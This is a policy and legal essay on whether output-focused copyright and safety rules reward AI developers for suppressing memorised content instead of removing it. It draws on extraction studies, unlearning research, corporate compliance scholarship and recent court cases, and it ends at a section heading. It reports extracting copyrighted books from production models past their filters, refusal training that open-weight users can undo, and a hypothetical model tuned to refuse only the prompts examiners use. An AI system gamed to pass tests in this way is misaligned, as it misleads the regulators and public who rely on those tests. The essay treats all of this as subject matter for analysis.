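# Do legal incentives reward suppressing AI model behaviour over removing it?

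## What is the difference between suppressing a model's behaviour and removing it?

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often have legal or other reasons to keep certain material from users, such as the text of a copyrighted book, a private person's address, or instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Suppression makes the model, or the software around it, less likely to show the material, but may leave the material in the model. Removal ensures that the data or knowledge no longer shapes the model, and the surest way to do this is to train the model without that data. The two can look the same to a user, and whether a court or regulator can tell them apart depends on what the law requires it to examine.

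### How a model comes to contain a book

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how strongly each node in a large network influences the next. During training, a program goes through an enormous body of text, has the model predict each next word or piece of a word (a "token"), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. To produce an output, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow the user's prompt. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will give "time" a very high probability. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to turn a general text predictor into a polite assistant.

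Most of what training leaves in a model's weights is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual shape of a detective story, but some of it is very specific. *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025), an essay on copyright by Cooper and Grimmelmann, a computer scientist and a law professor, defines memorisation for a legal audience. A model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction is narrower, and occurs when a user deliberately and successfully prompts the model to output such a copy. Memorisation therefore happens during training, and any extraction happens afterwards. A successful extraction proves that the text was in the weights, since it could have come from nowhere else, but a failed one does not prove that the text is absent. Cooper and Grimmelmann draw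 a comparison with the Google Books database, which holds complete scans, including the one page in ten that it permanently withholds from the snippets shown to searchers. They concede that "near-exact" and "substantial" have no natural cut-off, so anyone who measures memorisation has to choose one.

*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is a good worked example because researchers have measured how much of it one model has memorized. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time giving the model 50 tokens of the text and computing the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the 50 individual token probabilities,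 so even a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance will reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B far exceeded that threshold. Passages with a probability of at least 1% covered about 91% of the novel, and passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of it. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, the model produced almost the entire book. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, was below 0.4%. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, so whether a model "contains" its training data depends on the model and the work.

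### Five places where a developer can act

Suppose the developer of such a model wants no user to receive the novel. The earliest step it can take is to leave the book out of the training data. The model then learns only the parts of the book that other documents repeat. Cooper and colleagues observed this with Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. When they ran their test with *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates, they extracted only four short passages, all famous quotations that circulate widely online, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A model would presumably learn more of a novel as popular as *Harry Potter* this way, through fan sites and reviews. Once a model has been trained, deleting the book from the stored dataset does not change the weights. The developer has to train a new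 model from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive.

A cheaper option is to change the weights of the finished model, which researchers call machine unlearning. Some methods make the model less likely to produce the book's sentences. Others scramble the model's internal signals when the topic comes up, or train it to give substitute answers. None of these methods guarantees that the book's influence is gone from the weights, and many only hide it.

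Refusal training also alters the weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples that answer requests for the text with "I can't help with that". This makes the model more likely to decline, but it may retain the capacity to recite the chapter because the training doesn't target the stored text.

The two remaining measures leave the weights unchanged. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the developer's software places before the user's messages. It might tell the model not to reproduce copyrighted books. An output filter is software that blocks certain outputs before the user sees them, so the model may still generate a page of the novel word for word. The filter also has to recognise the novel, so the system must keep some information about it even if the model itself never had any.

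System prompts and filters work only where the developer runs the system. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets any suppressed behaviour along with the weights, and can leave out the filter, write a new system prompt and fine-tune the refusals away.

In practice, developers mostly suppress a model's behaviour rather than remove it. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a July 2025 meeting of academic experts and data protection regulators, held by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. The experts agreed that most developers relied on filters and did not yet routinely retrain models or edit their weights to delete information. Models with such safeguards can still contain memorised books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained near-verbatim text of copyrighted books from all four commercial systems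 they tested.

### Removal, suppression and five mismatches

The distinction between removal and suppression comes from *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024; shorter version at NeurIPS 2025), written by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers. They observe that people use "unlearning" for two unrelated goals: eliminating the effect of particular training data on the weights, and keeping particular content out of the outputs. Leaving the novel out of training achieves the first goal, while refusal training, system prompts and filters serve the second. They also class most weight-editing methods for generative models as suppression, because these methods make an output less likely without guaranteeing anything about what the weights still encode.

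Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removal. Let D be the training data and F the part to be forgotten. An unlearning procedure passes their test if the models it produces are statistically indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from models trained from scratch on D without F. The test compares distributions of models because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. A model that refuses can fail this test. For example, a model trained without *Harry Potter* might still produce a reasonable continuation of a sentence from it. A model that refuses every such request scores better on a crude measure of forgetting, but it behaves less like the model trained without the book.

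From the two goals Bogen and colleagues derive five mismatches between what people expect of unlearning and what the methods deliver.

**Suppression does not replace removal.** Information that a filter holds back is still in the weights, where it can surface under another prompt or influence other answers. If a statute requires the deletion of training data, a method that cannot guarantee deletion will probably not satisfy it. Preventing a model from mentioning a person also does not resolve her complaint that a company used her data without consent. Yoon and colleagues add the case of a developer who trains a model on someone else's worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission and must later undo it. The developer can easily block the original problems, but if the model learned from those solutions how to solve hard problems in general, the developer keeps that benefit,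 and a test that only repeats the original problems will not detect it.

**Removal does not guarantee suppression.** Models generalise, so they can produce things that were never in their training data. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse. It still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because people had licensed their own photographs in which he appears. A developer who wanted to prevent this by removal would have to decide how much to delete. Ridding a model of Spiderman might require deleting not only comics and film stills but also photographs of children in Halloween costumes, and even everything about spiders. The boundary is harder still to draw for dangerous knowledge, since a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. In these cases removal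 is the wrong tool on its own, and a developer who uses filters is not necessarily doing so to save effort.

**A model's outputs do not reliably show what it contains.** The weights are fixed once training ends, but the model generates new outputs for each prompt, and the possible prompts are endless. Researchers tend to judge unlearning by prompting the model and checking that the unwanted text does not appear. The model may still contain text that the test prompts missed. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that longer prompts and repeated attempts can produce passages that a single short prompt does not. A model can also output something that developers have removed from the training data. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records. A user enters that person's address and a few demographic details, and the model correctly infers her state of health from what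 it learned about similar people. A user can also paste the missing information into the prompt and have the model reason about it as though it had not been deleted.

**Neither suppressing nor removing a behaviour controls how people use a model's outputs.** An innocuous answer about one chemical reaction can be the missing step for somebody who already has the rest of a recipe.

**Unlearning has side effects.** Information in a model's weights is interconnected, and Gray and Smith report experts' warnings that unlearning facts about bioweapons may weaken a model's general knowledge of science, or even its essay writing. Filters also block too much, for instance a lawful parody along with the original.

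### What a legal rule can examine

The mismatches matter in law because a legal rule can apply to the data a developer used, the weights that came out of training, or the outputs of the finished system. Cooper and colleagues sort the issues in the pending American copyright suits into three questions: whether training on a protected work is fair use (an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent), whether the model itself is a copy of the work, and whether its outputs reproduce the work. Ahmed and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the two US judgments up to then dealt mainly with training and outputs, while a German court had held that text memorised in the model can itself be an infringing copy.

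What a developer gains by suppressing a behaviour depends on whether the rule covers the training data, the model or its outputs. Suppose a model has memorised *Harry Potter* but has an output filter that never fails. If the rule covers data, the filter is irrelevant, because the developer has already copied the book into the training set. A model-level standard applies to what the weights contain or can be made to yield, so the filter is irrelevant there too, and only a change to the weights could help. An output-level standard applies to what the deployed system produces, so the filter is enough to meet it. Retraining without the book would do no better on that test, and might do worse if the new model could still piece together passages from quotations elsewhere in its training data.

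Suppression is enough if the rule's only purpose is to keep the text from users. Bogen and colleagues suspect that the parties in many disputes really care about the outputs. A publisher who fears only that readers will get the novel free from a chatbot loses nothing if the text stays in the weights but never reaches them. But suppression does not protect a publisher who objects to copies of the novel circulating inside downloadable models, or a public that wants nobody to be able to recover instructions for a pathogen from a model's weights. Those purposes require removal, or something close to it, and testing outputs cannot show whether removal has taken place.

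The question is therefore whether a rule that covers only a model's outputs gives developers an incentive to suppress a behaviour rather than remove it, because suppression is cheaper and equally lawful, even when the rule's purpose requires removal.

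## Why would a firm pass a legal test without serving its purpose?

A legal test often measures something easier to observe than what lawmakers care about. For example, it may count the shares one company owns in another when lawmakers care about who is in control. A firm can then find a cheap way to pass the test without changing what the law was meant to address. Firms did this long before language models existed, and most research on the practice concerns tax, company accounts and employment discrimination. That research gives some reason to expect the same of AI developers who face an output-level standard.

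### Creative compliance

Doreen McBarnet, who studies how companies and their lawyers respond to regulation, describes four responses to a tax bill in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001). Some people pay willingly, and some pay while complaining. Others break the law, for instance by inventing expenses or taking undeclared cash out of the country. Those who can afford the lawyers may rearrange their affairs so that the tax no longer applies, although little has changed in substance. McBarnet calls this creative compliance, because it meets the letter of the law but defeats the policy behind it.

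A firm that practises creative compliance has a legal argument ready if its arrangement is discovered, often supported by a senior barrister's opinion, whereas a tax evader relies on not being caught. Whether the arrangement is lawful remains open until a court decides, and often no authority challenges it. If the scheme fails in court, the firm has misapplied the law rather than ignored it, so it avoids the penalties and stigma of fraud.

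Precise rules encourage this behaviour because a firm can see exactly what to avoid. British employers, for example, had to pay national insurance contributions on salaries but not on shares, so financial firms began paying large bonuses in shares that staff could sell at once. The government extended the charge to payments in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms then switched to fine wine, which staff could also sell but which was not traded on a recognised exchange.

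McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied a more elaborate case, the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. UK law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in the group's accounts, so that readers could see the finances of everything it controlled. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board.

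Suppose A wants to borrow heavily for a risky takeover without showing the debt. It sets up B with two classes of share, half ordinary and half preference. A takes the ordinary shares and its bank takes the preference shares, so A owns exactly half of the capital. A and the bank each appoint half of the directors, so A does not control who sits on the board. But A's directors have two votes each and the bank's have one, so on a board of four, A wins every disputed vote by four to two. B can borrow the money, A decides how to spend it, and the debt stays out of A's group accounts.

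In 1989 Parliament adopted a much broader definition, based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies then formed 50-50 joint ventures, claimed that neither partner exercised control, and left the ventures off both sets of accounts. McBarnet concludes that loose or rigid drafting is only half of the explanation. The other half is attitude, because creative compliance requires people who treat the law as material to work on, and they can do that with broad principles too.

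McBarnet's evidence comes mainly from in-depth interviews with lawyers, accountants, regulators and business people. Such interviews are a good way to learn how a scheme worked and how its designers justified it, but they don't reliably measure how many firms took part. She does describe the practice as pervasive and the orphan subsidiary as routine among well-known companies.

An AI developer could do something similar if a statute meant to stop anyone recovering instructions for a pathogen from a model defined a safe model as one that refuses a published list of dangerous requests. The developer could fine-tune its model to refuse everything on the list and release the weights with the knowledge still in them, which would be creative compliance. Filtering a novel out of a chatbot's output would not be creative compliance if the rule was meant only to keep the novel from the chatbot's users,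 so identifying creative compliance requires first settling what the rule is for.

### Cosmetic compliance

A firm can also satisfy a legal test by adding something that looks like good conduct. American courts and agencies often treat a company more leniently if it has an "effective" compliance programme, which typically includes a written code of conduct, staff training, audits and a way for employees to report violations. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argues that these programmes may largely be window dressing that earns a company legitimacy and a smaller penalty.

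Her main example is the 1991 federal sentencing guidelines for organisations. A court sets a base fine for a convicted company and multiplies it by a number between 0.05 and 4, depending on how blameworthy the company was. An effective compliance programme can lower the fine by up to 60%. A court can easily see that a company has a code of conduct and a training schedule, but will find it much harder to tell whether they prevented any misconduct, especially after a violation has occurred. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore buy a programme, continue as before and pay a smaller fine if it is caught. Honest companies have to buy one too, because any large organisation will have some violations and the penalties for lacking a programme are harsh.

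The evidence suggests that the programmes achieve little, but it is limited. In the most thorough study of ethics codes that Krawiec discusses, the 57 employees interviewed at four large Canadian companies could not point to specific occasions when their company's code had changed their behaviour, and some had never consulted it. Krawiec found only three large studies of whether programmes like those in the guidelines reduce lawbreaking, and none detected a deterrent effect. In one, companies with such programmes had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law. The researchers suspected that managers were using the programmes as cover, but a company with a bad record also has more reason to adopt one.

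The legal reward is uncertain too. Between 1994 and 2001, only two organisations received a lighter sentence for having an effective programme. Krawiec suggests this is probably because most of the companies sentenced were small and had little to spend on compliance, while large companies used their programmes as bargaining points in settlements. Companies still seem to have responded to the guidelines. In a 2000 survey of corporate ethics officers, 53% said the guidelines had a lot of influence on their organisation's commitment to ethics.

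An AI developer's equivalent of the compliance programme would be a filter, a published safety policy and a file of test results. A court can inspect these far more easily than it can find out what billions of weights encode. If judges came to expect a filter, even a developer that had left a disputed book out of training might have to install one.

### When firms' habits become the legal standard

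Vague laws leave firms and their advisers to work out what compliance means in practice. The sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity holds that organisations' own ideas of compliance gradually shape how judges understand the law. For example, the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but did not tell employers which internal procedures to adopt. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. These showed that an employer was paying attention to the law, but many did little to change whom it hired or promoted. Edelman called such measures symbolic compliance. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that organisations, and later judges, came to treat these procedures as signs of compliance.

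*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined how judges' deference to employers' policies relates to who wins. Deference here means using a workplace policy or procedure as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether it worked. Trained law students recorded each instance of deference in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. In a case from 2000, a woman said that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy required her to report harassment to that same supervisor and gave no protection against retaliation. The court still ruled for the employer, on the ground that "any reasonable policy will do".

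In the statistical analysis, each structure that a judge accepted without examining it was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the odds that the employee won anything. The drop was about 70% when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate, so an unexamined policy helped an employer nearly as much as one that had survived scrutiny. Deference also became more common. It occurred in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

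These are correlations, and a judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the grievance procedure afterwards to make the opinion more persuasive. Krieger and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole pattern, which persisted when they allowed for judges' politics and in rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. Not all the measures were empty. The researchers cite earlier work in which employers that accepted goals and timetables for hiring and promoting women and minorities, and had to answer for the results, ended up with more women and minorities in management.

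Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a legislature requires developers to take "reasonable measures" against memorised personal data but does not define the term. A judge who looks to industry practice for guidance will find that most developers rely on filters. The courts could then adopt an output-level standard that no legislator had chosen. Edelman's theory makes this plausible, but her evidence concerns employers, and judges may be more suspicious of software than of a personnel handbook.

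### Volkswagen's defeat device

The closest engineering parallel is the Volkswagen diesel scandal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), the company's engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. Stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and can aggravate asthma, were about to take effect. The engineers realised they could not design an engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers.

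Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. In the test, a car followed a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a machine with rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. When the software detected this sequence, it ran the emissions controls in full. It reduced them in normal driving, where, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

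Around 2012 some of the cars developed hardware faults. The engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining the exhaust system, so they changed the software to start cars in road mode and switch to test mode only when it detected a test. They also added the angle of the steering wheel as a further way to detect one. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars and told customers and regulators that it improved durability and emissions.

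Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW averaged at or below it. A diesel car could evidently comply outside the laboratory, though the measurements don't show what that cost BMW. For more than 18 months afterwards, Volkswagen employees gave regulators false technical explanations.

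Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. It had already agreed to settlements of $14.7 billion for the 2.0-litre cars and $1 billion for the 3.0-litre cars. Volkswagen estimated that recalling the 2.0-litre cars and compensating their owners would take up to $10.033 billion of the 2.0-litre settlement, according to the EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement*. The penalties and settlements total about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car.

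A developer could similarly train a model to refuse the prompts that examiners usually try while other prompts still produced the material. But most suppression differs from Volkswagen's defeat device. The Clean Air Act prohibits defeat devices, so in McBarnet's terms Volkswagen was breaking the law and disguising the fact, whereas an output filter may be lawful. Volkswagen also hid its software and lied about it, but a developer can describe its filter openly to regulators and customers.

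Volkswagen's controls ran fully only during the test, so the cars polluted in normal driving, whereas a filter runs for every user of the developer's service. When the filter works, it prevents the unwanted output in daily use as well as during testing. The remaining danger comes from people who find a way round it or obtain the model's weights. The scandal is good evidence that engineers will design to a predictable test when the real standard is expensive to meet, but it is no evidence that a developer with a filter is cheating.

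### A simple model of the choice

Almost all of this evidence comes from outside AI, and much of it consists of interviews, case histories and correlations. It supports the prediction that developers will be tempted to suppress material that lawmakers wanted removed if the legal test covers only outputs. It does not show how strong the temptation will be or how many developers will give in. Some may remove the material because they agree with the rule's purpose, and others may suppress it for reasons unrelated to law. We can, however, work out how the financial incentive to suppress depends on costs, sanctions and the test itself.

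Take a developer that wants to keep its total expected cost as low as possible, and define the following quantities:

- cS and cR are the costs of suppression and of removal.
- L is the cost of a legal sanction.
- pS and pR are the chances that the developer incurs the sanction because its system outputs the forbidden material, after suppression and after removal respectively.
- q is the chance that the legal test includes a probe of what someone could recover from the model.
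- r is the chance that such a probe succeeds against a model whose developer has only suppressed the material.

Suppression then has an expected cost of cS + (pS + q r)L. Removal has an expected cost of cR + pR L, on the assumption that a probe finds nothing once the material has really gone. Suppression is cheaper when

cR − cS > (pS − pR + q r)L.

The left side is the money the developer saves by not removing the material, and the right side is the extra legal risk it accepts in return.

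The following numbers are purely illustrative, in millions of dollars. Let suppression cost 1, removal 20 and a sanction 50. Let the chance of an output failure be 5% either way, and let a probe succeed against suppression 90% of the time. If nobody ever probes the model, suppression has an expected cost of 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5, and removal 20 + 0.05 × 50 = 22.5. Each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of a probe adds 4.5 to the cost of suppression and nothing to the cost of removal. The two are equal when 19 = 45q, which gives q = 0.42. Below that, suppression is cheaper. (The formula charges the developer twice if it fails on outputs and also fails a probe. Charging it once would raise the break-even point slightly.)

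Removal can also leave a higher chance of an output failure than suppression does, as with the image generator that could still draw Mickey Mouse. If removal leaves a 15% chance of failure and suppression still leaves 5%, the break-even point rises to q = 0.53, so removal is cheaper only if the developer thinks a probe is more likely than not.

Larger fines do not necessarily encourage removal. Under a pure output-level standard, q is zero. If suppression and removal carry the same risk of an output failure, a higher fine raises the cost of both by the same amount, so suppression still saves 19 million whether the fine is 50 million or 500 million. If removal carries the greater risk, a higher fine makes suppression even more attractive. Fines begin to favour removal only when there is a realistic chance that somebody will look beyond the outputs.

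How reliably a probe finds suppressed material matters as much as how often developers are probed. With the original numbers, removal is cheaper only if the product of these two probabilities, qr, exceeds 0.38. A probe that finds suppressed material only 30% of the time cannot meet that threshold, even if every developer faces one. Suppression also remains cheaper if the sanction is below about 21 million, even if every developer faces a probe that succeeds 90% of the time.

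A developer can both remove the material and install a filter, and often should. Suppose removal alone leaves a 15% chance of an output failure, and adding a filter for 1 million lowers this to 5%. The expected cost is 23.5 million with both and 27.5 million with removal alone, so any developer that removes the material has good reason to install the filter too. The realistic choice is then between a filter alone and a filter with removal, and the break-even point is q = 0.44. If nobody probes the model, adding removal to the filter costs the developer another 20 million without reducing its legal risk.

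## Do copyright courts judge a model's outputs or its weights?

Judges have had to decide how far to look beyond a model's outputs more often in copyright than in any other field of law. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Most challenge the copying of works for training, and a growing number challenge outputs. Until November 2025, courts paid little attention to the trained model itself.

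So far, the answer differs by country. American judges have looked at training and outputs, a court in Munich has twice held that a song in a model's weights is a copy, and the High Court in London has held that an image model is not a copy. Much of this may change on appeal. *AI and copyright* (2026), a July overview by the law firm Clifford Chance, found no final American decision on liability, even from a trial court.

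### The American cases and the missing text

American judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying was fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. None of these directly concerns what a model's weights contain, but a developer has a better argument on purpose and market effect if its model never recites the plaintiff's book.

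In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. They contended that the trained models retained compressed copies of the books. Judge William Alsup assumed this was true for the purposes of his ruling, the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, but still held that the training was fair use. Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to filter the outputs, and the authors did not allege that any user had received an infringing copy. Alsup compared this software to the limits Google puts on the snippets it shows from scanned books. If "the outputs seen by users" had been infringing, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case". *From Books to Bots* (2025), a guide for developers by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the absence of infringing outputs as central to the finding.

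*Bartz v. Anthropic* rewards suppression more clearly than any other copyright ruling. Judge Alsup assumed that the books were in the model's weights and still ruled for Anthropic, partly because of a filter. He did not have to decide how good the filter was, since nobody claimed that it had failed. Ahmed and colleagues later extracted book text from a production version of Claude, among other systems. The filter did not help Anthropic with the way it had acquired some of the books. Alsup held that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not fair use, and Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion. The settlement resolves only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

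Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Thirteen authors, mostly well-known novelists, had sued because Meta downloaded their books from "shadow libraries" and trained its Llama models on them. Meta had also trained the models further to stop them from outputting certain text from their training data. As a result, according to Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, neither side's expert could get Llama to output more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. The law firm Finnegan notes that the limit held even with "adversarial" prompts designed to make the model regurgitate its training data. Chhabria concluded that Llama could not generate enough of the books "to matter".

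Experts probed the model in this case, unlike in *Bartz*, but the fair use argument did not depend on whether the text was missing from the weights or only hard to extract. The text of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, was probably missing. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the book's opening sentences, the model wrote only a plausible imitation that named the hero. With the first sentence of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the same code produced hundreds of pages of the novel nearly word for word, so Orwell's estate would have brought very different evidence to court.

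Chhabria thought that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances because the model's output can compete with the originals. A model trained on romance novels, for example, can flood the market with new ones and reduce the original novelists' income. The thirteen authors hardly argued this point and offered no evidence for it, so they lost. If they had won on it, neither filtering the outputs nor erasing memorised passages from the weights would have been a defence, because the competing novels need not contain any copied sentences. The developer would have had to leave the books out of training or pay for them.

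In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the parties dealt with outputs by agreement. Music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics, and they asked the court for an interim order. In January 2025 the judge approved a deal on half of that request. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. If the publishers find that the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and respond, and the court can settle any remaining dispute. The agreement covers Claude's outputs and does not require changes to its weights. In March the judge refused the other half of the request, an order against using the lyrics for training. The agreement binds only the parties and contains no admissions, but it shows what they could settle on quickly.

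### A song in the weights is a copy in Munich

GEMA, which manages the rights of German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the model's parameters (its weights) contained the lyrics, and that this was an act of reproduction separate from any copy in an output. It ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose information about its use of the lyrics and to pay damages. In the guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik mainly objects that the court treated the possibility of reconstructing a work from the parameters as enough for reproduction, even without any physical copy inside the model. The case was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026.

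The same judges went further on 31 July 2026, in a case against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs from text prompts. Conventus Law describes the judgment in detail. Suno had trained its models on millions of recordings taken from YouTube. GEMA complained about six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Suno replied that its parameters held only mathematical patterns and could not store even 1% of the training data.

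Nobody can find "Daddy Cool" by inspecting a model's weights, so the judges had to infer its presence from the outputs. GEMA had prompted the software with each song's lyrics, title and a style tag, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. Lyrics constrain a tune slightly, because stressed syllables have to fall on stressed beats, but the same words can be set to entirely different music. The judges reasoned that when the output had the original melody anyway, the melody must have come from the model. Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the result by entering identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. The court answered that repetition does not steer a model, since the input, parameters and probabilities stay the same each time. One matching output per song was enough. Suno's argument about capacity also failed, because GEMA claimed only that the model stored these six works, and popular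 songs appear many times in training data.

European law gives authors control over reproduction "in any form", and the judges held that probability values on a server are such a form. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards detail but keeps what a listener can hear. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, they had described the lyrics as carried over completely. This time, it was enough that part of a work's content had been carried over into the parameters, beyond the general patterns a model normally learns. They also rejected the argument that a copy must be reliably retrievable.

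Suno relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy lawfully accessible works in order to analyse them by computer. The court accepted that the exception can cover AI training, including the format conversions and back-ups made in assembling a training set. But the judges held that it does not cover memorisation, because a model that memorises a song has taken in the song itself as well as analysing it. They added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, training on protected works falls outside the exception. Suno had also bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading, so its access was unlawful in any case.

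The court prohibited four separate acts, ordered Suno to disclose the scale of its use and held it liable for damages. The judgment was not final, and Suno could take it to the Munich Court of Appeal. To see what the ruling rewards, suppose Suno had run a perfect filter that compared every generated song with GEMA's catalogue and blocked every match. The right-hand column below is an inference from the court's reasoning, because the judges did not have to consider such a filter.

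| Act the court prohibited | Would a perfect filter have helped Suno? |
|---|---|
| Copying the songs for training, in the United States | Perhaps, by strengthening its fair use defence |
| Reproducing the songs in the model's weights, in Germany | Not in law, though GEMA would have struggled to prove it |
| Offering the public a model that holds the songs ready for retrieval | Probably, since users could not have retrieved them |
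| Reproducing the songs in outputs and communicating them to the public | Yes |

In the case in the first row, the Munich judges applied American law to the training because Suno trained its models in the United States. They rejected fair use on all four factors and distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because the training material in those cases had not reappeared in the outputs. An output filter would have removed that distinction, but Suno would still have had to explain how it got the recordings, since the judges treated how it got them as bad faith. They left open whether the weights are a copy under American law.

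Only the second row sets a standard for the model itself, and on paper it is strict. A developer can meet it by leaving the songs out of the training data, licensing them, or training in a way that avoids memorising them. Lemley and Cooper note that duplicates in the training data make memorisation more likely, so removing them is an obvious first step.

However, GEMA proved its case without access to the model itself, using 338 prompts to Suno's public service. If a filter had caught every match, the weights would have infringed just as much, but GEMA would have had no exhibits. In the previous section's cost model, the Munich rule raises q, the chance that the law applies to more than the outputs, but r, the chance that the probe succeeds, depends on what a claimant can get the finished product to produce. A court could change that by giving an expert access to the unfiltered model. These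 judges saw no need for an expert because they already found the outputs convincing.

The judgment leaves developers another way to benefit from suppression. As Conventus Law reads it, the court held Suno directly liable for offering the model because the songs were in the weights and the model also output them in response to open-ended prompts. This reasoning would not cover a developer whose model outputs a song only when prompts steer it towards that particular result. A court would then have to judge the developer as an intermediary and consider its role and intent separately. Refusal training that blocks ordinary requests but not determined ones could put a developer in that position, though the claim about reproduction in the weights would remain.

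### The High Court finds no copy in an image model

A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had sued over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on its photographs. By the end of the trial, it had dropped most of its copyright claim. It dropped its complaint about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped the one about outputs, since Stability had by then used a simple filter to block the prompts that produced the disputed images, which gave Getty what it could have won on that point. The judge therefore never ruled on the outputs.

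Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the Stable Diffusion model was itself an infringing copy. British law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The judge accepted that an article can be intangible, so software qualifies. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that a model which has never stored or reproduced the photographs is not one. Lemley and Cooper quote evidence she relied on: the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images", and any single image has only a limited effect on them. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

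The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. As Lemley and Cooper point out, they had different models, media and evidence before them. GEMA could show the Munich judges that a particular model produced particular songs. The evidence in London concerned how image models work in general, and most training images do leave only a faint trace. But researchers have extracted some individual images from Stable Diffusion. A claimant who did that with her own photograph would present an English court with facts much closer to those in Munich.

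If the ruling stands, a British developer has no copyright reason to remove anything from a model like this one, provided the training happened abroad. It needs only to block the outputs people complain about. The ruling would give less protection to a developer whose model could recite whole books, because the judge's premise was that the model stored no copies.

### European guidance asks for output safeguards

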